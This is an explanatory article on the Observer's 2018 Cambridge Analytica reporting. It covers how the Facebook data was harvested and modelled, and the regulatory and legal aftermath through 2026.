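# Carole Cadwalladr's 2018 reports on Cambridge Analytica and Christopher Wylie

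## What did the Observer report in March 2018, and how did the story reach print?

In March 2018 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper and sister paper of the Guardian, reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal data about some 50 million Facebook users, most of them without their knowledge, and had used it to build profiles of American voters. The New York Times and the British television programme Channel 4 News worked with the Observer and published their own reports within days. A month later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions about it in the US Congress.

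Carole Cadwalladr, a novelist and freelance features writer for the Observer, led the reporting. Her main source was Christopher Wylie, a 28-year-old Canadian data specialist who had worked at Cambridge Analytica in its early days. The firm was a subsidiary of SCL Group (Strategic Communication Laboratories), a British contractor for political campaigns, governments and armed forces. Alexander Nix was Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, and Robert Mercer, an American hedge fund billionaire and Republican donor, funded it. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) noted that week that Steve Bannon, later Donald Trump's chief strategist, had invested in the firm and sat on its board. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge psychologist whose company, Global Science Research (GSR), collected it through a Facebook quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife".

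### What was already public

Much of the story was more than two years old. In December 2015 the Guardian reported that the presidential campaign of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, was using a firm that had gathered Facebook data without permission. The paper already referred to "tens of millions" of users, as Techdirt pointed out in *Both Facebook And Cambridge Analytica Threatened To Sue Journalists Over Stories*. Zuckerberg (2018) told the Senate in written testimony that Facebook learned from Guardian journalists that Kogan had shared data with Cambridge Analytica, and that it then banned the app. Facebook also demanded that everyone holding the data certify that they had destroyed it. It did not inform the users or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Zuckerberg conceded at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) that this had been a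 mistake.

Fortune, Gizmodo, Mother Jones and other outlets followed up the Cruz story at the time. Business Insider reported in *Emails* that a Facebook policy manager, Allison Hendrix, responded by asking Cambridge Analytica whether the articles accusing it contained any inaccuracies.

In March 2017 the Intercept, an American news site, returned to the subject and put the number of users at 30 million. Cadwalladr had begun her reporting a month earlier with an article on Mercer's financial links to Cambridge Analytica. Her long May 2017 article, "The Great British Brexit Robbery", used Wylie as an anonymous source, according to the Wikipedia article *Cambridge Analytica*. Her work that year prompted inquiries by the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, as Slattery recounts in *Facing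 down Facebook*.

The taking of the data was already known by March 2018. The Observer and its partners added an insider willing to be named, company documents, a higher figure for the number of profiles taken, and evidence that some of the data had not been deleted as Facebook had asked.

### The articles and the film

The Observer published its news report online on Saturday 17 March and on its front page the next day. Cadwalladr and Emma Graham-Harrison, a foreign correspondent, described the harvesting as one of Facebook's "biggest ever data breaches". They wrote that Cambridge Analytica had used the data to build software that could predict and influence how people voted, according to CJR's summary in *The media today* (2018). Common Dreams (2018) reported that they cited company documents and former employees, and said the data was taken in early 2014. The Observer also disclosed that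 Kogan held a position at St Petersburg University in Russia.

The companion piece, *‘I made Steve Bannon’s psychological warfare tool’*, was a profile of Wylie. Cadwalladr described how his interest in personality traits as a clue to political behaviour had led to the firm's formation, and set out Bannon's part in it. Wylie told her that "we 'broke' Facebook", and described using the data to send people political advertisements suited to their psychological makeup, a method the firm's staff called psychographics. InsideHook noted that, in the profile, Wylie dated Bannon's interest in the technology to 2013 and had documents showing that in July 2014 the firm had pitched its work on American voters to Lukoil, a Russian oil company whose head was close to Vladimir Putin.

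Cadwalladr went further in the profile than in the news report. She wrote that Wylie "may have played a pivotal role in the momentous political upheavals of 2016". Documents about where data came from cannot support that claim, even with its "may", because it requires evidence about voters.

The New York Times was more guarded on this point from the start. Matthew Rosenberg, who wrote its story with Nicholas Confessore and Cadwalladr, was asked on American public radio that Sunday whether the firm had changed people's minds. He replied, in WLRN's *Cambridge Analytica 'Harvested Private Information'* (2018), "I don't think we have the evidence to back that up". He was much firmer about the data. He said the app told users it was for academic research while Cambridge Analytica was paying for the collection throughout, so nobody could claim that the firm had stumbled on a dataset and bought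 it.

The Times also reported that Mercer had invested $15 million, according to the summary in PhoneArena's *NY Times*. Nix had recently told a committee of the British Parliament that his companies had never done business in Russia, but Rosenberg's team found SCL brochures that contradicted this. Rosenberg called the Russian connections "unexplained." According to Wylie, as cited in Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica harvested 50 million Facebook users' data for Trump campaign*, about 30 million of the profiles held enough information for the firm to match them to other records.

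Channel 4 News had an interview with Wylie and, unlike the newspapers, film of Nix selling his services. Between November 2017 and January 2018, an undercover reporter met Nix and two colleagues, Mark Turnbull and Alex Tayler, at London hotels. The reporter posed as a fixer for a rich client who wanted candidates elected in Sri Lanka. When the conversation turned to damaging an opponent, Nix suggested that the firm could "send some girls around to the candidate's house", or film the candidate accepting a bribe and post the recording online. Turnbull said the firm would then "put information into the bloodstream of the internet" without anyone recognising it as propaganda. Channel 4 News reported in *Revealed* (2018) that the executives also boasted of work in more than 200 elections.

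The company denied using entrapment or bribes for any purpose, and said it routinely drew prospective clients out to detect unethical intentions. It also complained, in a statement that KQED carried, that Channel 4 had edited the film to "grossly misrepresent" the talks. The film is good evidence of what Nix was willing to offer a customer, but much weaker evidence of what the firm had done, since salesmen exaggerate. The Washington Post, in a report that the Press Herald reprinted, noted that Channel 4 had offered no evidence that the firm used such methods in its work for the Trump campaign, which had paid it at least $6 million.

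Cambridge Analytica said it had hired GSR in good faith and had deleted all the data once it learned that GSR had broken data protection rules. It also said it had used neither the Facebook data nor personality-based advertising for Trump.

### How Cadwalladr secured the evidence

Cadwalladr found Wylie by trawling LinkedIn for people connected to the firm. One of them told her to look for Wylie, "the guy who knows about the Facebook data", and she and Wylie were soon talking on the phone for two hours a day. She described this on BBC radio in the week of publication, as Tobitt reported in *Observer's Carole Cadwalladr* for the trade magazine Press Gazette.

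Wylie had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so before he would speak under his own name, he needed grounds for arguing that the public interest outweighed the contract. His word alone was not enough. In a second article whose title also begins *Observer's Carole Cadwalladr*, Tobitt (2018) quotes Cadwalladr on the months she spent "gathering other evidence and talking to people" to build that case. Wylie gave her documents, and other former employees talked.

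Wylie insisted on an American newspaper. He argued that the votes and the data were American, so Americans should hear the story from a paper of their own. Cadwalladr came to see two more advantages. Facebook would appear before Congress but not before Parliament, and American law makes libel claims much harder to win than English law does. She first approached the New York Times in August 2017, but it did not join forces with the Observer until three weeks before publication.

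Channel 4 News had become interested in Cambridge Analytica's work in Kenya and contacted Cadwalladr. British broadcasters need legal clearance before they film in secret, and she says the programme relied on ten months of her reporting to get it.

Journalists variously described Wylie as a former employee, a former contractor, a data scientist and a co-founder. He was also a party to the events he described, because Facebook named him among the recipients of Kogan's data. In the days after publication, Facebook announced that Cambridge Analytica and Kogan had accepted a forensic audit and that Wylie had not. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Facebook hoped the announcement would stir scepticism about his information (*How Facebook Made Its Cambridge Analytica Data Crisis Even Worse*, 2018). These are fair reasons for caution about what Wylie said of his own importance,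 but weaker reasons to doubt the claims he could document.

### The last week before publication

Cambridge Analytica's lawyers wrote to the Guardian's publisher after the May 2017 article, and by March 2018 they had sent three letters threatening to sue for defamation. Channel 4 News also received legal threats over its film.

Almost a week before publication, all three news organisations asked Facebook to respond to their allegations. For several days they received only a note on background. On Friday 16 March, Facebook sent the Observer a pre-action letter, the formal warning that comes before a lawsuit in English law. Cadwalladr panicked at first, but the Observer's lawyers thought the paper had a strong position and advised it to go ahead.

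At about 1.30 the next morning in London, still Friday evening in California, Facebook announced that it was suspending Cambridge Analytica, SCL, Kogan and Wylie from its platform. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Paul Grewal (2018), Facebook's deputy general counsel, wrote that the company had received reports "several days ago" that not all the data had been destroyed. He did not mention that the reports came from journalists who were about to publish. According to Bloomberg's source, Facebook had not independently checked the reports. Morris (2018) wrote in Fortune that the announcement looked timed to pre-empt the newspapers.

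The suspension nearly disrupted the newspapers' plans. Editors at the New York Times were under pressure to publish sooner, and the Observer's staff spent the next two hours waking their own senior editors to confer with them. Graham-Harrison stayed up all night rewriting the news report to include the suspension. When the story went up on Saturday, Cadwalladr posted it on Twitter, writing "Yesterday Facebook threatened to sue us. Today we publish this." Wylie complained on Twitter that Facebook had suspended him for blowing the whistle on something it had known privately for two years.

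Accounts of Facebook's letter to the Observer conflict. Cadwalladr said that Facebook had sent it to no other news organisation, but the Times told Bloomberg that it too had received a letter, which it did not regard as a legal threat. Both statements can be true if Facebook threatened legal action only against the Observer and merely argued its case to the Times. Cadwalladr also said that outside lawyers had accused the Observer of "false and defamatory" allegations, whereas Facebook told Axios, for *Cambridge Analytica data scandal highlights chaos at Facebook* (2018), that it had written to explain why "breach" was the wrong word.

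Zuckerberg gave a different explanation on 11 April, when Representative Tony Cárdenas asked him in the House about the threat. "I think that there may have been a specific factual inaccuracy," he replied. He added that the paper had most of the details right and that Facebook had not objected to those. He never identified the error, and Cárdenas, short of time, cut him off when he began to return to it. Cadwalladr said the lawyers had been responding to her email, not to the article. A reporter seeking a reply puts the allegations "in their strongest form", she told Tobitt, and may print something more moderate.

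By then Facebook's executives had stopped defending the letter. Campbell Brown, its head of news partnerships, told Variety it was "not probably our wisest move", as MediaPost reported in *Threat To Sue Guardian Was Unwise, Facebook Exec Admits* (2018). Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told a parliamentary committee that Facebook had thought such letters were "accepted cultural practice in the UK", and said he was sorry that journalists saw it as an attempt to stop them getting the truth out.

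### The quarrel over the word "breach"

On the morning of 17 March, California time, Grewal added a paragraph to his announcement. He wrote that the claim of a data breach was "completely false" because Kogan had asked for access and got it, everyone involved had consented, and nobody had broken into a system or stolen a password. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, made the same argument on Twitter, then deleted his posts, complaining that people had read them uncharitably. Cadwalladr replied, "We are calling it a data breach." The Observer kept using the term, as CBS News noted in *Facebook's fight against the phrase "data breach"*.

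The word "breach" mattered legally, because a company that suffers one may have a legal duty to tell the people affected. Confessore of the Times accused Facebook of playing word games that mattered a good deal to regulators. Rosenberg, who defined the term loosely, said that a private company had ended up with information it was not supposed to have, that most of the users had no idea, and that "to us, that's a breach". Alex Hern, a Guardian technology journalist, made a more technical argument. He suggested that Kogan had got the data by telling Facebook a convincing lie, which security specialists call social engineering.

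The technology site Motherboard also thought "data breach" was incorrect and would confuse readers, and pointed out that many security researchers agreed. It added that the Times had used "breach" only once and otherwise called it a "leak". Techdirt was undecided about the term, since users had handed over the data and Facebook had only made that easy, but thought it ludicrous to threaten a newspaper with a libel suit over the word.

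Facebook was right that this was not a breach in the narrow sense that security engineers use, because Kogan used access that the company gave every developer. But Grewal was wrong to say that everyone had consented. In his own announcement, he put the number of people who downloaded the app at about 270,000, and the rest of the 50 million were their friends. At the time, Facebook's friends permission let an app collect data about people who had never installed it, and Grewal counted a friend's unchanged privacy settings as consent.

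### Disputes between the reporting partners

Later in 2018 Mark Di Stefano of BuzzFeed News reported that relations among the collaborators had been far worse than their joint publication suggested. On 23 February, less than a month before the broadcast, Cadwalladr's lawyers wrote to ITN, the company that makes Channel 4 News. They accused it of breaching contract and confidence and warned that she was seeking an urgent injunction. She wanted its transcripts, the names of its sources on the story, and an undertaking not to approach anyone connected with Cambridge Analytica without her agreement. Her editors at the Observer learned of the letter only when Channel 4 went to them to settle the matter.

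Cadwalladr's trouble with ITN had started the previous autumn. She was originally going to present the programmes, but the only contract she and ITN signed was a non-disclosure agreement covering her source material. Her long Twitter threads about Russia and Brexit worried the lawyers, because British broadcasters must meet the regulator Ofcom's impartiality rules, and in November executives decided not to put her on screen. One source told BuzzFeed News that she was angry afterwards at hearing so little about the undercover filming. On 10 April, after the films had been broadcast, she used data protection law to demand everything ITN held about her, including the encrypted messages of eight named journalists and editors. ITN's lawyer objected, and she dropped the demand.

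Cadwalladr did not deny the legal letter. She attributed it to "serious source protection concerns", said one of the sources had taken parallel legal action, and maintained that the aim was to hold everyone to an agreed publication date, not to stop the film. She disputed that Channel 4's editorial code had ever been an obstacle and said she had been willing to let the channel approve her tweets for two weeks. She added that neither she nor the Observer had received anything, including credit, for the work she gave the programme. She also thought the article fed a stereotype that women who assert their rights are "difficult". Channel 4 News replied that it had made every effort to reach an amicable agreement and had given her due credit.

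The quarrel with the BBC was about access. While Channel 4 was in production, Cadwalladr offered the Brexit part of the story to Panorama, the BBC's main current affairs programme. Sources at both broadcasters saw this as an attempt to play them off against each other. James Stephenson of BBC News said that Panorama had asked for all the evidence and not received it, had faced limits on whom it could approach, and could not meet its own standards in the time available. Cadwalladr says it was Wylie who decided to go to Panorama, and then to return to Channel 4 when Panorama dropped the project.

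The allegation about the New York Times has the least support. Unnamed sources told BuzzFeed News that Cadwalladr had said she would take her material to the Washington Post. She called it "categorically untrue" that she had made such a threat, and she never took the material there. Rebecca Corbett, an assistant managing editor at the Times, did not address the allegation and said the paper was proud of the story. The Guardian did not answer directly when asked whether it had known of Cadwalladr's legal moves against ITN. Its spokesperson said investigations of this kind always involve "moments of friction and tension".

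## How was the Facebook data taken, and what was built from it?

The March 2018 reports only outlined how Kogan's app had collected the data. The details came later, from Kogan's evidence to Parliament and from investigations by the ICO and the FTC. The fullest account is the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and never answered the complaint, so the FTC's commissioners treated its allegations as undisputed, as Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission*. The allegations were never tested at a hearing, although Kogan's own account agrees with them on most points.

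### An old app and a new customer

Kogan met Wylie, who then represented SCL, in early 2014. SCL already wanted to measure voters' personalities, and Kogan believed it was planning to do this by telephone, with ten questions a call. Kogan introduced Wylie to David Stillwell of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, who owned a large collection of Facebook data and personality test results called myPersonality. Stillwell decided not to sell it because he had told the participants that it was for academic work. He and his colleague Michal Kosinski then offered to predict personalities from new data that Kogan would collect, but they wanted $500,000 and SCL dropped them.

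Kogan took on both jobs. He and Joseph Chancellor, a researcher in his laboratory, set up GSR in May 2014. On 4 June, GSR contracted with SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica, to supply personality scores for people in 11 American states.

Kogan benefited greatly from already having an app on Facebook. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, immediately for new apps and after a year for existing ones. An app registered that June would have been too late. The ICO reported in July 2018 that Kogan's existing app gathered most of its data during the one-year grace period.

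Newspapers called the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but that was the last of its three names. Kogan first called it the CPW Lab app, after his laboratory, and used it in academic studies with 5,000 to 15,000 participants. He renamed it the GSR App for the SCL project. Kogan writes in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that it became a free quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" only in late 2014, after the collection for SCL was over, and that only a few hundred people used it in that form. If he is right, the popular account of an amusing quiz that spread across Facebook is wrong. GSR found its participants through a market research company.

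### What participants saw and what GSR took

Over the summer of 2014, Qualtrics, a survey company in Utah, recruited Americans in four waves. Each participant earned three or four dollars for answering questions and logging in to Facebook through the app. SCL covered the cost, which Kogan put at about $800,000 and the FTC at more than $500,000. SCL and Cambridge Analytica also supplied some of the questions, including several on national security that interested an American client.

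Half of the participants at first refused to give the app access to their profiles. A reassurance was then added to the survey: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app took each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent identifier that leads to the person's profile. It also took their gender, birth date, current city, list of friends and Likes (the public pages they had "liked"). It took the same data about each friend, except for the list of friends, and also took the friend's name. In his written evidence, Kogan included the participants' own names in the data taken, which makes the reassurance more misleading than the FTC alleged.

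The ICO's list of what the app could collect is longer and includes users' timeline posts, email addresses and private messages. Kogan said he collected private messages only for his academic studies, from perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 participants whom he had told about it. The FTC did not list messages among the data GSR harvested for SCL.

Participants could also have learned more from Facebook's login screen and the app's terms of service. The login screen listed the data the app requested about them and their friends, Kogan told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The terms, which were behind a link, let GSR sell or license the data for any purpose. But the clause on the app's purpose mentioned only research into what Facebook data can predict about people, not politics. Kogan said that Wylie had given him these terms and that he should have read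 them more critically.

GSR deleted the references to academic use before it collected anything for SCL. This complicates the statement by Rosenberg of the New York Times in March that the app told users it was for academic research. Still, a participant who read the word "research" and saw nothing about elections could easily have concluded that the research was academic.

The friends saw none of this, and nobody asked them anything. Grewal had counted their unchanged privacy settings as consent. The ICO concluded that users of the app had not given sufficiently informed consent, "in particular in relation to the data of friends".

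Facebook's rules allowed an app to collect friends' data and use it to improve the service for the person who had installed the app, but not to use it commercially. Kogan had also promised Facebook that his app was only for research, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the penalty notice that the ICO issued to Facebook in 2018. He could therefore gather data for a university study, but could not supply it to a political consultancy.

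Kogan accepted that his conduct was "inconsistent with the language" of Facebook's policy but denied breaking it, arguing that a document Facebook did not act on was not really its policy. He said his terms of service had claimed the right to sell data for at least a year and a half, and Facebook had never mentioned it. This is a weak defence of Kogan, but it is a sound criticism of Facebook. The ICO made much the same criticism, saying that Facebook had never compared his terms with its own policy and had no system for doing so.

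### Why the published numbers differ

Estimates of the number of installers are similar. The FTC put it at 250,000 to 270,000, and the ICO at up to about 320,000. The larger figures differ because they count different groups of people.

Facebook later estimated that the data covered "up to 87 million" people worldwide, including both installers and their friends. That is about 320 profiles for each of the 270,000 installers. Kogan told MPs that each participant brought in 200 to 300 people on average, which makes 54 to 81 million in total, and fewer after removing people who were friends with more than one participant. By his figures, 87 million is therefore an upper limit. The ICO counted more installers, which lowers the ratio to about 270, within Kogan's range. The 50 million in the March reports was a lower estimate of the same total, and the FTC later put the number of friends at 50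 to 65 million.

The figure of 30 million is the number of Americans whose profiles GSR passed on. Kogan told MPs that "we gave SCL 30 million people", and the FTC counted at least 30 million identifiable American consumers. The figure also matches Wylie's estimate of how many profiles the firm could link to other records. The first delivery, for the 11 states, covered only two or three million people. The rest came in 2015 under a second agreement, for which SCL paid GSR £230,000.

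Between 50 and 87 million people had their data taken from Facebook without their knowledge, and Cambridge Analytica received about 30 million profiles. If SCL paid $800,000 for participants, each of those profiles cost it less than three cents to collect.

Facebook estimated that the app had accessed the data of about a million British users, though at most 1,765 people in Britain had used it. The app reached the rest through the friends permission. To account for the million, the British participants would have needed some 570 friends each, with no overlap, so many of the million were probably friends of participants abroad. Kogan said that SCL received data only on people who gave an American location.

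### From Likes to personality scores

GSR had survey answers from the participants but not from their friends. It got around this by drawing on a 2013 paper in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a person's Likes could be used to estimate personality, politics and much else. Matthew Hindman, who studies how digital firms build audiences, explained their method and Kogan's version of it in *How Cambridge Analytica’s Facebook targeting model really worked* (The Conversation, 2018).

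Suppose Sam, in Virginia, took the survey in July 2014. Sam's friend Dana, in North Carolina, had never heard of it. Dana had liked 12 pages, including those of a poetry magazine and an art museum.

Sam's answers produced five numbers, one for each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The next step was to build a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, with a 1 where the person had liked the page and a 0 everywhere else. Such a table is almost all zeros. Facebook had more than 150 million pages, by Kogan's count, and most had too few fans among the participants for anyone to work out what liking that page alone implied.

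Kosinski and his colleagues dealt with this by compressing the table. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that approximates a table X as a product of three smaller ones:

X ≈ UΣVᵀ

V gives every page a weight on each of a small number of dimensions, and U and Σ together give every person a position on them. The 2013 paper used 100 dimensions. Nobody chooses or names the dimensions, but pages that tend to share fans get similar weights, so one dimension might separate people who like poetry and museums from people who like stock-car racing.

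A regression then links the positions to the survey scores. For openness it has the form

openness = a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₁₀₀d₁₀₀

where each d is a person's position on one dimension. The values of a and the b's are those that come closest to reproducing the openness scores of people like Sam, who took the survey.

Dana's scores can be calculated from her Likes alone. This example uses invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 100. Suppose the weights of the 12 pages she liked add up to 3 on the first dimension (d₁) and −1 on the second (d₂). If the regression for openness, on a scale of one to five, is 3.5 + 0.2d₁ − 0.1d₂, her predicted openness is 3.5 + 0.6 + 0.1, or 4.2. Four more regressions predict her other traits. Kogan generally wanted at least ten Likes before he had confidence in a score, so Dana's 12 would have been enough.

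GSR then looked for Dana in the American voter records SCL had supplied, and sent the matched record back with her scores. The FTC thought the project would have had little value without this step, because a campaign needs to know which voter a score belongs to. GSR and Cambridge Analytica had run a small trial of the matching before they paid for the full survey.

Kogan's version compressed the Likes differently. "We didn't exactly use SVD," he told Hindman, because SVD can work poorly when some people have many more Likes than others. He described his own technique as "a multi-step co-occurrence approach" and had not made it public, so outsiders could not reproduce it exactly. He confirmed that it worked similarly, by reducing the Likes to fewer dimensions.

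The same procedure can predict any answer in a survey. The four waves also asked about party leanings, how often people voted and their views on controversial issues, and Kogan modelled those answers for GSR too. Hindman argued that even the personality scores were largely a proxy for demographics. A group the model scored as low in openness and high in neuroticism might equally be described as less educated older Republican men. Kogan himself called the scores "highly inaccurate".

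### Who received the data

Kogan said that SCL received names, demographic details and scores, and in 2015 also friendship links and Likes for about 500 pages that SCL chose. He estimated that those pages made up 4 per cent of each person's Likes, and said GSR never gave SCL the full set. The FTC found that in spring 2015 GSR also gave SCL the Facebook data on which Kogan had trained the model. This seems to conflict with his account, unless the training data was itself a limited selection. SCL combined what it received with large amounts of commercial data about American voters, as the ICO (2020) told Parliament when it closed its investigation.

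Kogan said the largest copy of the data went to Eunoia Technologies, a company Wylie set up after leaving SCL. He said Eunoia received all the American profiles with all their Likes, in exchange for other datasets that never arrived. Wylie said he had refused to work with Kogan after learning that GSR was a private venture. Kogan called that claim "a fabrication". Each man had reason to blame the other, but the ICO had its own evidence that Kogan had shared Facebook data with Eunoia. GSR also gave an anonymised copy to Kogan's Cambridge laboratory, and predictions based on the data to a colleague in Toronto.

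### The promises to delete it

According to Kogan, the deletion that Facebook demanded after December 2015 also covered derivatives, meaning anything the recipients had computed from the data. He certified in the first half of 2016 that he had deleted everything, and SCL gave Facebook a certificate as well. When an MP asked him what checks Facebook had made, he replied, "None at all."

He partly defended Facebook on this, arguing that an audit catches honest people who have missed a file, while a dishonest person can always hide a hard drive under the mattress. That is a fair point about audits, but the ICO faulted Facebook for responding too slowly even after the Guardian's article alerted it. Chancellor, Kogan's partner in GSR, also knew the project from the inside and had gone to work for Facebook in November 2015.

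More evidence that data remained emerged through 2018. On the night of 23 March, ICO investigators searched Cambridge Analytica's premises and seized several servers, some of them already disconnected from the firm's systems. By July the ICO held datasets, from the searches and from other parties, that it believed included the Facebook data or material derived from it. Copies also seemed to have spread to systems outside the firm, and the ICO thought this called the deletion certificates into question. The FTC alleged a year later that individuals or companies still had the data, or models based on it. In 2020 the ICO said it had found data in various Gmail accounts and on servers, though it could not always tell whether a file had come from Kogan's app.

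This is strong evidence that copies still existed after the certificates were signed, but weaker evidence that anyone lied in signing them, because carelessness would explain files left in old email accounts as well as deceit would. Deleting the profiles would not have settled the matter, because the firm effectively kept the data as long as it kept its models. Hindman compared the model to a photograph that someone shrinks before throwing away the original.

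## What happened to Cambridge Analytica and Facebook afterwards?

Cambridge Analytica closed within seven weeks of the Observer's report. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, kept growing but was still paying to settle claims over the affair in 2026.

### The end of the firm

Cambridge Analytica's board suspended Nix on 20 March 2018, the day after Channel 4 News broadcast its undercover film. Tayler took over as acting chief executive.

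Elizabeth Denham, the head of the ICO, announced on 19 March that she would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's London offices. Auditors working for Facebook were already inside that evening and left at the ICO's request. A High Court judge did not grant the warrant until 23 March, so the firm had four days' notice of the search.

On 2 May Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections announced that they were closing and starting insolvency proceedings. They blamed a "siege of media coverage" that had driven away almost all their customers and suppliers. They maintained that they had done nothing unlawful, and cited Julian Malins, a barrister they had hired, who had concluded that the facts did not support the allegations. The claim that publicity had ruined the business is plausible, since no regulator had yet penalised the firm.

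The official sanctions came later and were modest. In January 2019 SCL Elections pleaded guilty to ignoring an ICO order to give David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held about him, and a London court fined it £15,000. That July Nix and Kogan settled with the FTC. They agreed to delete the data and not to mislead people again about how they collected it, but neither admitted the FTC's allegations. In 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies. He did not dispute that he had let his companies offer "potentially unethical services", which included bribery stings and campaigns to discourage people from voting.

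### Zuckerberg in Congress and the audit of other apps

Zuckerberg testified to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 and to a House committee the next day. "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry," he said. He conceded that Facebook should not have taken Cambridge Analytica's word that it had deleted the data. When Senator Richard Blumenthal showed him Kogan's terms of service, which he had not seen before, Zuckerberg accepted that Facebook should have noticed that they conflicted with its own rules.

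Since 2012 Facebook had been under an FTC order not to mislead its users about privacy. Zuckerberg told the lawmakers that he did not believe the company had violated the order.

He also promised that Facebook would investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 restrictions, ban any developer who had misused the data, and tell the people affected. In May 2018 Facebook said it had examined thousands of apps and suspended about 200. By September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 developers. It said a suspension did not necessarily mean an app had endangered anyone, since many were suspended because their developers had not answered its questions.

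Facebook did not publish the audit's internal report, and fought in court to keep it sealed. Kint (2026) writes in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that the report emerged about five years after the hearings. Jason Kint, who runs a trade association of digital publishers and is a persistent critic of Meta, adds that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had access to user data. That is evidence of how widely Facebook had opened its platform, but the developers did not necessarily misuse the data.

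### The regulators' penalties

The ICO was the first to act, announcing in July 2018 that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law in force when Kogan collected the data. *Facebook Is Getting Its First Big Fine Over the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Meyer, 2018) pointed out that the European Union's new data protection regulation allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. The maximum for Facebook would have been about $1.6 billion, based on its 2017 revenue. *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big* (Meyer, 2018) reported that Facebook asked for a smaller fine and the ICO refused.

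The ICO fined Facebook on two legal grounds. Facebook had processed data unfairly, because users' consent was inadequate, and had failed to keep the data secure, because it had not checked the apps properly. Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that British users' data had ever reached Cambridge Analytica. Kogan's account supports Facebook on that point but does not rebut the complaint about consent. The two sides settled in October 2019, and Facebook paid the full £500,000 without admitting liability.

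The American penalties were far larger. On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, mainly for breaking the 2012 order. *Meta's $50m reckoning*, a survey of the cases by the law firm MinterEllison, notes that the Cambridge Analytica affair exposed the violations but that the penalty covered much more. The FTC alleged that Facebook had led users to think they could limit their data to friends, even though the friends permission gave apps used by those friends access to it. Facebook had also allegedly let some favoured developers keep that access for years after saying it would end. The FTC also objected to how Facebook used facial recognition, and to its use of phone numbers for advertising when users had supplied them for security. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

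The settlement also required Facebook to assess the privacy risks of new products, obtain independent audits and create oversight at board level, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying, and could be prosecuted if he did so falsely.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the deal. Chopra objected that the violations came from a business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting as much data as possible, and that the deal didn't change it. Both thought the FTC had given up too much by releasing Facebook and its executives from other claims. Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a judge would probably have awarded less, and that the penalty was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The $5 billion penalty was far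 larger than any previous one for a privacy violation, but it was less than three months of Facebook's profit at the 2018 rate, and no executive paid anything.

On the same day, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced a $100 million settlement with Facebook. In its complaint, the SEC alleged that for more than two years Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that someone had. Facebook again neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC had also questioned Zuckerberg under oath, and released the transcript in 2022 after a lawsuit under freedom of information law. Kint writes that the transcript revealed that Zuckerberg had cut a reference to Cambridge Analytica from a video address in 2017, months before the Observer's main report.

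### Lawsuits by users and shareholders

Facebook users began suing in 2018, claiming that the company had illegally shared their data with Cambridge Analytica and other outsiders. The courts combined their cases in San Francisco. Facebook argued that it had disclosed its practices in its user agreements. *Facebook parent Meta pays record $725 million to settle Cambridge Analytica scandal* (Rosenblatt, 2022) reports that Meta agreed in December 2022 to pay $725 million, which the users' lawyers called "the largest recovery ever achieved in a data privacy class action". ITPro's *Meta to pay $725 million in Cambridge Analytica lawsuit settlement* adds that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge also sanctioned Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, for what he called a "bad-faith effort to throw obstacle after obstacle" in the users' way.

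In December 2024, Meta reached a smaller agreement, worth A$50 million, with the Australian privacy regulator. About 311,000 Australians may have had their data exposed, though only 53 had installed Kogan's app.

The FTC had been divided over whether Zuckerberg should be held personally responsible for the violations. Shareholders raised the same question in Delaware, where they sued Meta's directors on the company's behalf. They alleged that the board had agreed to pay the FTC billions more than necessary in return for protecting him from personal liability, and they wanted the defendants, who included the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, to reimburse the company. Before the trial, the court sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, for deleting emails from a personal account, according to the Associated Press' *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit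 against Zuckerberg, other Meta leaders*.

The trial opened in July 2025. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified on the first day that he had supported the FTC settlement. The parties then settled before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified, so no court has decided whether Meta overpaid the FTC to shield Zuckerberg. The terms became public in November. *Meta Will Pay $190M, Change Policies To End $8B Privacy Suit* (Konnath, 2025) reported that they were a $190 million payment, a stronger whistleblower programme, and new rules on conduct and insider trading.

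A separate group of investors is still suing in California. They claim that Facebook hid the risk of data misuse and that its shares fell when the truth came out. Meta appealed to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal in November 2024, allowing the suit to continue.

### The settlements with the states

American states could sue under their own consumer protection laws, regardless of what the FTC had agreed. On 3 March 2026, California obtained a $50 million judgment and a permanent injunction on how Facebook handles the data it shares with app developers. PPC Land reported that the state had accused Meta of deceiving people about their control over who could see their information.

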